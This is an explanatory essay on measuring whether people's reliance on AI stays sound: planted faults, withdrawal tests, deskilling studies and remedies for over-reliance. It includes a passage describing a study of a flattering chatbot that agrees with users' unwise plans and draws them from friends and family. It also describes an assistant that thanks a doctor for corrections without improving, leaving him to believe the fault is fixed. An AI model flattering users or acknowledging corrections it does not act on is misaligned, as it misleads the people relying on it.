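Suppose Dr Price and Dr Hall each work through five rounds of stored cases, two weeks apart. The assistant tends to give the old dose when a prescription has recently changed. After each round, both doctors tell it about the error. The tester has set up Price's version to improve in response and Hall's to stay the same. The figures are invented:

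| Round | Faults in Price's drafts | Price catches | Faults in Hall's drafts | Hall catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 14 (70%) | 20 | 18 (90%) |
| 2 | 15 | 12 (80%) | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| 3 | 10 | 8 (80%) | 20 | 13 (65%) |
| 4 | 10 | 9 (90%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| 5 | 10 | 9 (90%) | 20 | 8 (40%) |

Hall starts as the better checker but ends up missing 12 faults in a single round, while Price misses one. Over the five rounds, Hall misses 35 faults and Price 13. Their overall catch rates, 65% and 80%, don't show that Hall's rate fell while Price's rose. Hall's 50-point fall has a margin of error of about 25 points, so it is unlikely to be chance. Price's 20-point rise has a margin of about 27 points, so it could be chance, although errors became rarer in her drafts, which usually makes people miss a larger share of them.

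Comparing two doctors cannot show that the unchanging assistant caused Hall's decline. To test that, the tester would randomly assign a group of doctors to each version and compare the average change in their catch rates. A third group, who use the unchanging assistant and are told at the start that it will not change, would help explain any difference.

An assistant that never changes could wear down a doctor's checking in at least two ways, which call for different remedies. Hall may have given up because his corrections achieve nothing, or he may have stopped looking because the assistant thanked him each time and he assumed the problem was fixed. To find out which, the tester can ask him how often the assistant now gets changed doses right. If he says 50%, he knows about the fault and has stopped acting on it, so he needs fewer drafts to check or a different tool for those letters. If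 he says 95%, he needs to see the assistant's actual record.

The tester should also count the corrections Hall sends separately from the faults he catches. Once it is clear that the assistant doesn't learn, a doctor can reasonably stop explaining the error to it and just fix the dose by hand. A doctor who reports nothing but catches 18 faults out of 20 is still checking the doses, whereas Hall has stopped checking, so his patients would get the wrong doses.

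## Taking the AI away

In a withdrawal test, people work without the AI for a planned period or on a planned set of cases. The test shows whether they can still do the work themselves, whereas planted faults show only whether they still notice the AI's mistakes. After a year of approving an AI's drafts, a doctor might write letters as well as ever, or she might have forgotten how to adjust a dose for a patient with weak kidneys.

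The tester can hold out individual cases, such as one letter in ten for which the assistant produces no draft, or switch the assistant off for a whole week. Held-out cases disturb the practice less, and because they come up all year, they can show when a decline begins. A week without the assistant reveals problems that single letters don't, such as a growing backlog. Either way, the tester should choose the cases or dates at random, because doctors who chose for themselves would probably write the easy letters and leave the hard ones to the assistant. Someone also has to check the unaided letters before they go out, because a doctor who is out of practice could harm a patient.

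Unplanned outages provide similar evidence without an experiment. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes a call centre whose staff handled chats faster during outages of their AI assistant than they had before they started using it. They had apparently learned something from the assistant, though speed alone doesn't show that their answers were good.

### Compared with whom?

The tester should compare people's unaided work with their own earlier baseline and with the work of people who never had the AI. The invented figures below, for the share of letters with the right dose, show why both comparisons are necessary:

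| Group | Unaided at the start | Unaided after six months | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors with the assistant | 95% | 90% | −5 points |
| Experienced doctors without it | 95% | 94% | −1 point |
| Trainees with the assistant | 60% | 75% | +15 points |
| Trainees without it | 60% | 85% | +25 points |

effect of using the AI = change in the group with it − change in the group without it

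The effect is −4 points for the experienced doctors and −10 points for the trainees. The trainees haven't lost any skill, but they have gained much less than they would have without the assistant. If we compared them only with their own baseline, they would seem to have done well with it.

An employer who wants everyone to have the assistant can still create a comparison group by giving it to half the practices six months later. The groups need to be fairly large. With 20 experienced doctors in each group, 40 letters from each doctor and an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the difference between the final scores has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the tester could easily miss a 4-point effect. Doubling the letters per doctor barely helps, while doubling the number of doctors reduces the margin to about 4 points. Subtracting each doctor's baseline score also helps.

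### Lost skill or a changed routine

People may do badly on their first day without an AI for reasons other than lost skill. Two experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) show how hard it is to separate these reasons.

In the first experiment, participants worked on 12 fraction problems and then three more. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 and could get answers by asking it. The sidebar then disappeared without warning. This group solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, while a control group that never had the AI solved 74% and skipped 11%.

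But only the AI group lost part of its screen. The researchers also excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, a test that weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying the AI's answers. Exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so the control group probably ended up with stronger participants.

The second experiment corrected both problems. The researchers decided whom to exclude using a short test given before the AI appeared. They also gave the control group a sidebar containing solutions that everyone had already seen, and removed it at the same point as the AI. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6 (71% against 77%), and the gap in problems skipped could have been due to chance. Since the researchers changed both things at once, we can't tell how much of the original gap came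 from the vanishing sidebar.

Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget how to do fractions, so the remaining 6 points probably reflect less practice or less effort. Liu and colleagues suggest that AI leads people to expect immediate answers. Participants also faced no penalty for wrong or skipped answers, so they lost nothing by giving up.

A longer test can separate the possible explanations more thoroughly. The checks in this table are assembled here, and nobody has validated them as a set:

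| Why work gets worse | Likely pattern | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | A bad first morning, then quick recovery | Warn half the doctors the day before |
| Missing tools or time | Accurate letters that go out late | Bring back the old templates and allow as much time as the work used to take |
| Less effort | More short or unfinished letters | See whether the gap shrinks when doctors know that a colleague will read every letter |
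| Lost skill | Errors that continue for days despite warning, tools, time and effort | Offer a refresher and record how long recovery takes |

Removing the AI without warning is better practice for an outage, but warning doctors first gives a better measure of their skill. How long they take to regain their old accuracy also matters. If they need two days, the main danger is a short outage. If they still haven't regained it after two weeks of practice, the employer can't count on them as the backup.

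### Good practice, poor exams

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested nearly 1,000 high-school students on mathematics. Some practised with a tool that worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used a tutor, built on the same GPT-4 model, that gave hints and had instructions designed to protect learning. PsyPost adds that the trial took place in Turkey in autumn 2023 and included four 90-minute sessions. These were the results compared with students who had no AI:

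| Tool | Grades in practice, with the AI | Grades in a later exam, without it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-style tool | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor with safeguards | 127% higher | Little or no loss |

A school that looked only at practice grades would have judged both tools successful. The trial compared two designs directly, so it is good evidence that the design of an AI tool affects what people learn from it. It doesn't show that anyone forgot mathematics they already knew.

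Studies of programmers also measure skills that people are still acquiring. In Shen and Tamkin (2026), *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 52 programmers, most of them junior engineers, learned an unfamiliar code library with or without AI. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the trial, reports that those with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz about ideas they had used a few minutes earlier. According to InfoQ (2026), those who asked the AI about concepts scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%.

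In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 85% of students who worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code right afterwards, compared with 48% of those who used ChatGPT. At a later test, 41% of the ChatGPT group couldn't recall any line, compared with 4% of the others. Recall is weaker evidence about skill, because a student may forget a particular line but still be able to write another. The students without AI had also spent nearly twice as long on one of the tasks.

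AI can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), one study session raised students' scores on a test taken without AI by 1.02 standard deviations, and having AI during the session added roughly a quarter of that again. A smaller benefit remained a week later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that people who asked the assistant for explanations benefited most. For people who had it write text for them, the benefit disappeared once they had to work without it.

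That experiment also shows why withdrawal tests need close supervision. Students who had studied with AI were more likely to break the rules of the first test. When the researchers excluded everyone who admitted doing so, the estimated benefit fell to 0.15 standard deviations.

Most of these studies don't establish that asking for explanations preserves skill or that asking for answers destroys it, because people chose how to use the AI, and that choice may reflect ability or motivation. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, people who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, and those who asked for hints solved 76%. People who said they hadn't used the AI at all solved 89%, compared with 77% for the control group, who never had it. Leaving the AI unused wouldn't have improved anyone's fractions, so the non-users were probably stronger or more motivated to begin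 with.

The same problem affects *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), in which people solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask for AI help. Those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute afterwards, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. Whatever the cause, people were faster with the AI than they later were without it, so a tester can't infer unaided skill from aided work.

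Yao's own research covers a much longer period, following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. The records don't show who used AI, so Yao looked for traces it might leave, such as more problems solved at the first attempt and fewer quick retries. Ordinary users who showed this pattern more strongly after ChatGPT's release tended to improve more slowly, gaining about 18 fewer rating points (roughly 6% of the average gain) for each standard deviation increase in the pattern. Among users who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI, the link was weaker and could have been due to chance. Among recent entrants who reached one of these contests, those who shifted more towards the pattern tended to have higher team scores, though the evidence was borderline (p = 0.055).

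Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds filtered out people who let AI do their practice for them. That is plausible, but programmers who are improving will also solve more problems at the first attempt, which could explain the higher scores without any AI.

Yao also describes a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues with practising patent lawyers. In a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it outperformed a control group. Junior lawyers did no better than the control group on average, but more of them scored either poorly or well. The tester should therefore look at the spread of unaided scores as well as the average.

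### Colonoscopies without the AI

Students who rely on an AI may fail to gain a skill, and experienced professionals may lose one they already have. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a much-discussed study from Poland, examined the second risk in 19 experienced doctors at four centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The centres introduced an AI that marked possible growths on the screen, and from then on a random schedule determined whether it was on or off on a given day.

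In the three months before they started using the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies (226 of 795). Over about three months afterwards, the rate on days when the AI was off was 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never got the AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, which could have made the doctors hurry. The researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent looking. The fall was largest at centres that had started with high detection rates, where some decline was likely by chance alone.

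The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. The later group also included more men, who tend to have more adenomas. But on days when the AI was on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of colonoscopies (186 of 734), also below the original 28.4%. Perhaps the doctors had become so much less careful that the AI could not make up for it, or perhaps the patients or the workload had changed in ways that lowered detection on all days. After adjustment, the difference between the AI days and the original period could also have been due to chance.

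Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, came closer to a full withdrawal test. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The researchers counted how often the doctors found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before the AI | With the AI | After its removal |
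|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's performance after the removal differed significantly from its performance before. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a moderate loss. They also gained nothing measurable from the AI, so they had little reason to come to depend on it. The inexperienced doctors did gain, but three of them performed only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each after the removal. They were also still learning the job, which may have hidden a loss.

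Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differed because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If regular use of AI makes doctors look less carefully, that habit might fade once they stop using it. A tester should therefore use both held-out cases and a longer period without the AI. If doctors do badly on the held-out cases but recover during the longer period, they have probably changed their habits rather than lost their skill.

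In another study, Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years and found that their detection rate without AI did not decline. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this a reassuring signal. But Pedersen and colleagues note that three years is long enough for doctors to improve through experience alone, which could mask a loss of skill.

### Long use without a withdrawal

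Other long studies measured people's use of AI but never took the AI away. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times over six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. The share who used AI daily rose from 52.4% to 95.7%. Accuracy on four mathematical problems was 95.2% on the easiest and 47.8% on the hardest. On the hardest problem, participants' belief that they were right exceeded their accuracy by 34.6 points.

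Accuracy fell from easier to harder problems, not from earlier to later months, so the fall doesn't show that anyone lost skill. Some participants left and others joined between surveys, and there was no comparison group without AI. The study does suggest testing people on the hardest problems, because they were most likely to get those wrong and were most overconfident about them.

*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (De Jong, 2026) describes a field study by Kahr and colleagues of logistics professionals who worked with an AI planning system over a long period. The planners came to trust the system despite recognising its imperfections, partly because it was consistent and transparent. De Jong points out that such studies examine how people rely on an AI over time, but not whether they keep the ability to reason without it. Even if the planners'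 trust was well founded, the study doesn't show whether they could still draw up a plan by hand.

De Jong also warns that when a tool prompts people to think before accepting advice, they may come to reflect only when prompted. They would then lose both the advice and the habit of reflection when the tool is removed. A withdrawal test should therefore remove the prompts along with the AI.

### Does it matter if a skill is lost?

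A good tool can be worth using even if people lose a skill by relying on it. Suppose a doctor's letters are right 95% of the time when she works alone and 98% of the time with the assistant, but after a few years her unaided accuracy has fallen to 85%. If the assistant is unavailable for 1% of the year, her lost skill lowers her average accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, while the assistant raises accuracy by 3 points the rest of the time. If a colleague can cover the outages, her lost skill doesn't lower accuracy at all.

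This calculation assumes she stays at 98% with the assistant. Suppose 10% of the drafts contain a wrong dose and she corrects 80% of those, so 2% of her letters go out wrong. If she needs the fading skill to recognise wrong doses, she might catch only 50% of them, and 5% of her letters would go out wrong. She would be no more accurate with the assistant than she used to be alone, and the harm would occur on every ordinary working day. If an update also doubled the number of wrong drafts, 10% of her letters would be wrong.

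Shen and Tamkin found that using AI impaired people's ability to read and debug code, which programmers need to find an AI's mistakes. Their participants were learning a new skill, though, and experts might keep the ability to spot errors for longer.

Noticing a failure can also take less skill than doing the work. Any careful person can see that the dose in a letter differs from the one in the patient's record, and software could check this too. But if the dose matches the record and is unsafe because the patient's kidneys have got worse, probably only someone who could have worked out the right dose would notice. The tester should therefore compare unaided accuracy with the catch rate for each kind of fault. If unaided accuracy falls but the catch rate holds steady, patients' safety did not depend on the lost skill.

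The backup needs testing as well. A second AI system built on the same model may make the same mistakes, and colleagues who have all used the assistant for years may be equally out of practice. Switching off the assistant for everyone at once, with outside staff on hand, would show whether the whole practice can carry on without it. Even a good backup doesn't help if nobody notices that a draft is wrong.

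Yao adds that people at the top of a field need skills that AI lacks, both to catch its errors and to advance knowledge. A practice might manage well today because its senior doctors learned to prescribe before the assistant existed. If its trainees never learn, it could have nobody to check the assistant in 20 years. Losing a skill therefore makes reliance unsound when people need that skill to notice failure, or when nobody else can do the work.

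### Advice and companionship

Someone who confides in a chatbot for months about a failing marriage may also come to depend on it. There are no right answers to score, so the tester has to look for the effects elsewhere, such as in the person's relationships.

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 people in the United States to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or no chatbot. The flattering chatbot agreed with users, the neutral one presented several perspectives, and the challenging one offered counterarguments. People with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks. Many of the topics involved doing something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone.

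By the end, people with the flattering chatbot were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family. Their preference for friends and family was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than that of people with the neutral chatbot. They were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), though they did not spend significantly less time with other people. They reported stronger intentions to act on the chatbot's advice than either of the other chatbot groups did.

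These effects are small. If the scores are normally distributed, then in about 56 of 100 random pairs, the person with the neutral chatbot would report higher social satisfaction than the person with the flattering one. The researchers had planned to examine satisfaction but classed the analysis as exploratory. They paid people to hold the conversations and did not follow up with them after the chatbot was taken away, so the trial can't show who would have kept using it or found it hard to stop.

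In a separate experiment, 500 people briefly tried all three styles, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one. They were more likely to say it understood them best, but not that it gave the most useful advice. Continued use is therefore poor evidence that a chatbot gives good advice.

Another long-term study, by Kirk and colleagues, examined AI that tries to build a relationship with its user. *Beyond Feeling Better* (Wang, Young and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that extended use can increase people's attachment and intention to continue without a matching improvement in wellbeing. A tester who asked only whether people liked the chatbot and wanted to keep using it would mistake this for success.

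### Measures without an answer key

Wang and colleagues propose judging emotional support by whether people keep their ability to manage feelings, cope with problems, make their own decisions and stay close to others. The idea is largely untested. They examined the titles and abstracts of 60 papers that built or evaluated emotional support systems. Of these, 57 aimed mainly at immediate relief, and none reported measuring these abilities or following users over time.

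One of their measures records where people take their troubles:

share taken to the AI = occasions taken to the AI ÷ (occasions taken to the AI + occasions taken to other people + occasions handled alone)

Suppose Nora starts confiding in a chatbot about her marriage in January. The table gives her figures for that month and two possible versions of June:

| | January | June, first version | June, second version |
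|---|---|---|---|
| Took it to the chatbot | 4 | 12 | 24 |
| Talked to someone | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Handled it alone | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Share taken to the chatbot | 20% | 60% | 60% |

In the first version of June, the chatbot seems to have replaced some of Nora's conversations with people. In the second, she talks to people as often as before and takes additional troubles to the chatbot. The share is the same in both, so the tester also needs the counts. A comparison group would help show whether the chatbot caused the change, since Nora's friends might have moved away or grown tired of the subject.

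The tester can also check whether Nora can stop using the chatbot. She could agree to a week without it, with a date fixed in advance, the name of someone to call and the right to end the test at any time. The tester would record how distressed she was, what she did instead, and whether she went back and why. Nobody should take emotional support away from a vulnerable person without warning. Wang and colleagues cite research in which advance warning reduced people's distress at losing a chatbot, and recommend helping users find other support when a service changes or closes.

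If a user finds it hard to stop using an AI system, that doesn't prove their reliance is unsound. Most people would find it hard to go a week without talking to their closest friend, and that doesn't make the friendship unhealthy. It is more worrying if the user has nobody else to turn to, or wants to stop and can't.

For that reason, the tester should also ask whether Nora, on reflection, endorses her reliance on the chatbot. Wang and colleagues want users to keep control of their goals and final decisions, and accept that someone may freely choose to rely on an AI's guidance. In January, Nora could write down what she wants from the chatbot, such as help preparing for difficult conversations with her husband. In June, the tester could show her that note and the record of her use, and ask whether she is content with how things have turned out.

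The timing of that question matters because a chatbot that agrees with everything Nora says may also have persuaded her that she needs it. The tester can ask once while she is using it and again at the end of her week away. If she approves both times and still has people to talk to, heavy use is no reason for concern. If she approves during a comforting conversation but not after a week of managing without the chatbot, the second answer should count for more, unless she was too miserable by then to think clearly either.

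## Reaching a verdict and acting on it

Reliance can fail in one respect and hold up in others, so averaging the test results would hide the most useful information. An invented case shows how to read them side by side. Two hospitals each have 20 pharmacists who review the doses an AI system recommends. Each team handles 1,000 recommendations a month for six months, and 2% are wrong every month.

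In the first and sixth months, every pharmacist receives one planted fault and works through 20 stored cases without the AI. The tester also challenges some of the AI's right and wrong answers with evidence, such as a blood test result. The authority score is the discrimination score from these challenges.

| | First team, month 1 | First team, month 6 | Second team, month 1 | Second team, month 6 |
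|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (out of 7) | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Correct advice accepted | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Planted faults caught | 18 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Authority score | 60 points | 20 points | 60 points | 58 points |
| Unaided accuracy | 88% | 85% | 88% | 72% |

Managers at the first hospital would see nothing wrong if they looked only at trust and how often the pharmacists accept good advice. Routine results would not alarm them either, because the share of correct doses falls only from 99.8% to 99.1% when the number of wrong doses that get past the pharmacists rises from about 2 a month to 9. An audit of 100 doses in the sixth month would have a 40% chance of finding no errors.

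Yet the first team now misses almost half of the planted faults. Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, gives a p-value of about 0.03. That p-value is approximate because the same people supplied both sets of results. With so few faults, the true fall could be anywhere from about 10 to 60 percentage points.

The authority score helps to explain the fall. When challenged, the pharmacists used to abandon 70% of the AI's wrong answers and now abandon only 30%, while they still abandon 10% of its right answers. They are ignoring evidence that they would once have acted on. They can still do the work themselves, since their score when working alone slipped only from 88% to 85%, which chance could easily explain.

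The first team's reliance is therefore no longer sound. It has grown although the AI has not improved, and it no longer changes in response to evidence. It also puts patients at risk if the AI gets worse. If an update made 10% of recommendations wrong, the team would miss 45 wrong doses a month, compared with 10 at its old catch rate.

The second team has lost some skill but catches as many faults as before and still responds to evidence. Its reliance is sound for now, as long as someone else can do the work during an outage and some of the faults it caught took a pharmacist's knowledge to spot. An employer who tested only unaided work would retrain the second team but not the first.

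*Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) treats doing a task and overseeing it as separate abilities that can change independently. Like the first team, people may check less while still fully able to check, but checking less could later weaken that ability.

Real data also show that agreement with an AI reveals little about how it affects decision quality. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, analysed over 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in four medical studies. Clinicians and AI agreed in up to 81% of cases, but the AI's effect on decision quality varied widely. It was greatest for X-rays, while clinicians reading MRI scans tended to keep their first answers and so missed much of the possible benefit.

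### When checking pays

A pharmacist on the first team might object that she checks less because she has learned that the AI is usually right. Whether that is a good reason depends on what a check is worth. Checking pays when

error rate × chance of catching the error × loss from a missed error > cost of a check

Suppose a check catches 70% of errors, a missed error costs $500 on average, and each check takes $3 worth of time. At a 2% error rate, a check saves an average of 0.02 × 0.7 × $500 = $7, which is more than it costs. At a 0.5% error rate, it saves $1.75, which is less than it costs. The break-even error rate is 3 ÷ (0.7 × 500), or about 0.86%.

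The AI in the invented case is wrong 2% of the time, so the pharmacist should still be checking. If it had improved to 0.5%, her lower catch rate might be a sensible response, but her lower authority score would not be, because a blood test that contradicts the recommended dose makes an error much more likely. If half of the doses contradicted by a blood test are wrong, a check is worth $175.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) gives a fuller version of the rule. In its model, someone who finds an error must redo the work, which takes time and may fail. If redoing a dose costs $10 and the pharmacist gets it right 85% of the time, catching an error saves an average of 0.85 × $500 − $10 = $415, and a check at a 2% error rate is worth $5.81.

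They also show that a worker can rationally stop checking while the employer loses. Suppose a missed error costs the hospital $500 but costs the pharmacist $150 worth of trouble. A check is then worth $2.10 to her but takes $3 of effort, so she skips it, and the hospital misses out on a net gain of $4. Small differences in ability can also produce large differences in behaviour. If a missed error costs her $220, checking is worth the effort when she catches 70% of errors ($3.08) but not when she catches 65% ($2.86).

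The rule treats all recommendations alike, but people can choose which ones to doubt. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates the loss from following an AI too often or too rarely from the loss from following it in the wrong cases. Suppose a pharmacist and the AI disagree 100 times, the AI is right in 80 of these, and the patients' notes are enough to settle every case. She follows the AI 90 times, including 14 times when it is wrong, and gets 82 cases right. If she had still followed it 90 times but chosen the cases perfectly, she would have got 90 right. So she loses 10 right answers by following the AI too often and 8 by following it in the wrong cases.

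Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with an AI's help. People followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss in performance came from accepting the AI's advice on the wrong questions. Persuading the first team just to follow the AI less often might therefore achieve very little.

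### What the rule leaves out

An average loss of $500 can conceal rare disasters. Suppose one missed error in 1,000 kills a patient, and the hospital values that loss at $10 million. The average loss rises to about $10,500, and at a 0.5% error rate a check is worth about $37 instead of $1.75. But a hospital that had missed 1,000 errors would have a 37% chance of having seen no fatal ones, so it might not be able to tell from its own records that the true average is so high.

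The rule also treats errors as independent, but one faulty update could give hundreds of hospitals the same wrong dose in the same week. A second AI system may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

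Finally, checking may keep a skill alive. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a person whose skill grows with practice and fades when the AI does the work. If the person always delegates a share *p* of the work, their skill settles at

(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p + Δp)

on a scale from 0 to 1, where Δ measures how strongly skill fades without practice. With Δ set to 2, someone who delegates 10% of the work ends up at 0.82, and someone who delegates half ends up at 0.33.

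People who delegate more whenever the AI outperforms them have no such stable middle position. In the model, they drift towards either full skill and no delegation or full delegation and no skill, and a better AI makes full delegation more likely. Their results may improve at first and later fall below what they would have achieved without AI. The model is a theory about possible patterns, not a forecast, but it suggests adding the value of practice to the rule. At a 0.5% error rate, a check would be worth making if it preserved more than $1.25 of skill.

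### False verdicts

The results can also mislead in ways that have nothing to do with the rule. The signs in this table are assembled here, and nobody has validated them as a set:

| Apparent result | Possible explanation | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| People check less carefully | The later faults were harder than the earlier ones, or harder than real errors | Outside pharmacists who work without the AI also do worse on those cases |
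| People check well | They have learned to spot the test | They catch planted faults but miss natural errors, or miss a new kind of planted fault |
| People have become more vigilant | They reject nearly everything | They accept less correct advice as their catch rate rises |
| People's habits have changed | The supplier changed the model | Everyone's results change in the same week, and so do the answers to a standard set of requests |

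The first hospital can rule out some of these explanations. If half its pharmacists received one set of faults first and half received the other set first, harder faults cannot explain the fall. A stable error rate on standard requests makes it unlikely that the model changed, though its errors could have become harder to notice. If the pharmacists had been rejecting advice indiscriminately, their acceptance of correct advice would have fallen below 95%.

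A test may also exaggerate a real weakness. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they thought came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong, compared with 79.7% and 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists. This is strong evidence that wrong suggestions mislead experts, but the figures can't be used to predict how many errors radiologists miss at work, because the suggestions were simulated and 30% of those after the first ten were wrong.

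### When people can check but don't

The first team needs a remedy that gets its members checking again. A general warning to be sceptical would probably not be enough, since such a warning made no difference in Peters and Scharlau's experiments. There is better evidence for having people commit to an answer before they see the AI's.

In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026), trainee teachers chose a plan and a reason for it in 12 classroom scenarios. Half of the AI's recommendations were misleading. In those cases, trainees who judged first chose the experts' plan and reason 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for those who saw the advice first. When the advice was good, the figures were 65.2% and 66.2%. That difference could be due to chance, but the study doesn't rule out a moderate drop in accuracy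 from judging first. It also used fixed texts and took place at a single university.

Judging first is a "cognitive forcing" step, which makes people think before they can accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps with 199 people. The steps reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than those who don't. They also made people follow less of the correct advice, as *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing steps failed to reduce the AI's influence on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

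The wording of the step matters too. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans for writing tasks. Asking them what the plan assumed reduced over-reliance most, without adding to mental effort. Asking what would happen if a step in the plan changed was less effective, although users thought it more helpful. Asking both questions brought no further benefit. A hospital could try asking, "What does this dose assume about the patient's kidneys?"

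All these steps take time, so it makes sense to use them where errors are most likely. Suppose the AI marks 10% of its recommendations as low-confidence, and these contain 80% of its errors. If the overall error rate is 2%, then 16% of the marked recommendations are wrong, and checking each one is worth $56. Only 0.44% of the rest are wrong, so checking one of those is worth $1.56, which is less than the check costs.

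This works only if the labels are accurate. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), 184 people solved logic puzzles before and after seeing advice from a simulated AI. Their accuracy rose by 20 percentage points where the AI's stated confidence matched whether it was right, and by only 2 points where it did not. A tester should therefore check the labels against known answers before relying on them.

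Cheaper checks would also help. *The Checking Problem* (2026) suggests that the cost of checking may limit the use of AI in regulated firms more than the frequency of errors does. It recommends asking suppliers whether a system can detect its own errors and whether users can trace its citations. If a check cost $1.50 instead of $3, it would pay for itself even at a 0.5% error rate.

If pharmacists skip checks because the effort isn't worth it to them, the hospital can change their incentives. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) proposes a bonus for making decisions independently of the AI. A bonus for any override could encourage needless ones, so rewarding caught errors and giving pharmacists time for checks would be safer.

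Colleagues' habits may also matter. In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Ahana Biswas, 2026), the measure of over-reliance rose from about 0.30 to 0.51 when simulated workers could see their peers accept AI answers unchecked. Making checks visible reversed the effect. Nobody has shown that real pharmacists would respond the same way, but letting them see one another's checks would be inexpensive to test.

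### Explanations that depend on trust

Explanations alone are an unreliable remedy. *From model failure to system harm* describes a trial with 457 clinicians, whose diagnoses were 11.3 percentage points less accurate when they had help from a biased AI. Showing them image-based explanations of its output made no significant difference to the harm. According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 people found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. An explanation that points to the blood test used to set a dose is therefore more promising than a paragraph of general reasoning.

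*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested changing the explanation according to the person's trust. Doctors diagnosed 30 cases, and lay people answered 30 science questions, with a simulated AI. They answered before and after seeing the AI's advice, learned the right answer and rated their trust from 0 to 10. When doctors initially disagreed with the AI's wrong diagnosis, they switched to it 26% of the time at high trust and 8% at lower trust. When they initially disagreed with its right diagnosis, they rejected it 68% of the time at low trust and 40% at other times.

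Those figures describe only the problem. To test a remedy, the researchers showed some groups reasons why the AI might be wrong when participants rated their trust above 8, and reasons in its favour when they rated it below 5. At high trust, the reasons against the AI reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23% across three settings. At low trust, the reasons in its favour reduced under-reliance by 13% to 31%. Showing the same explanations all the time worked less well. A forced ten-second pause at high trust also reduced over-reliance, but the researchers tested it only with lay people. Each group of doctors had only 20 members.

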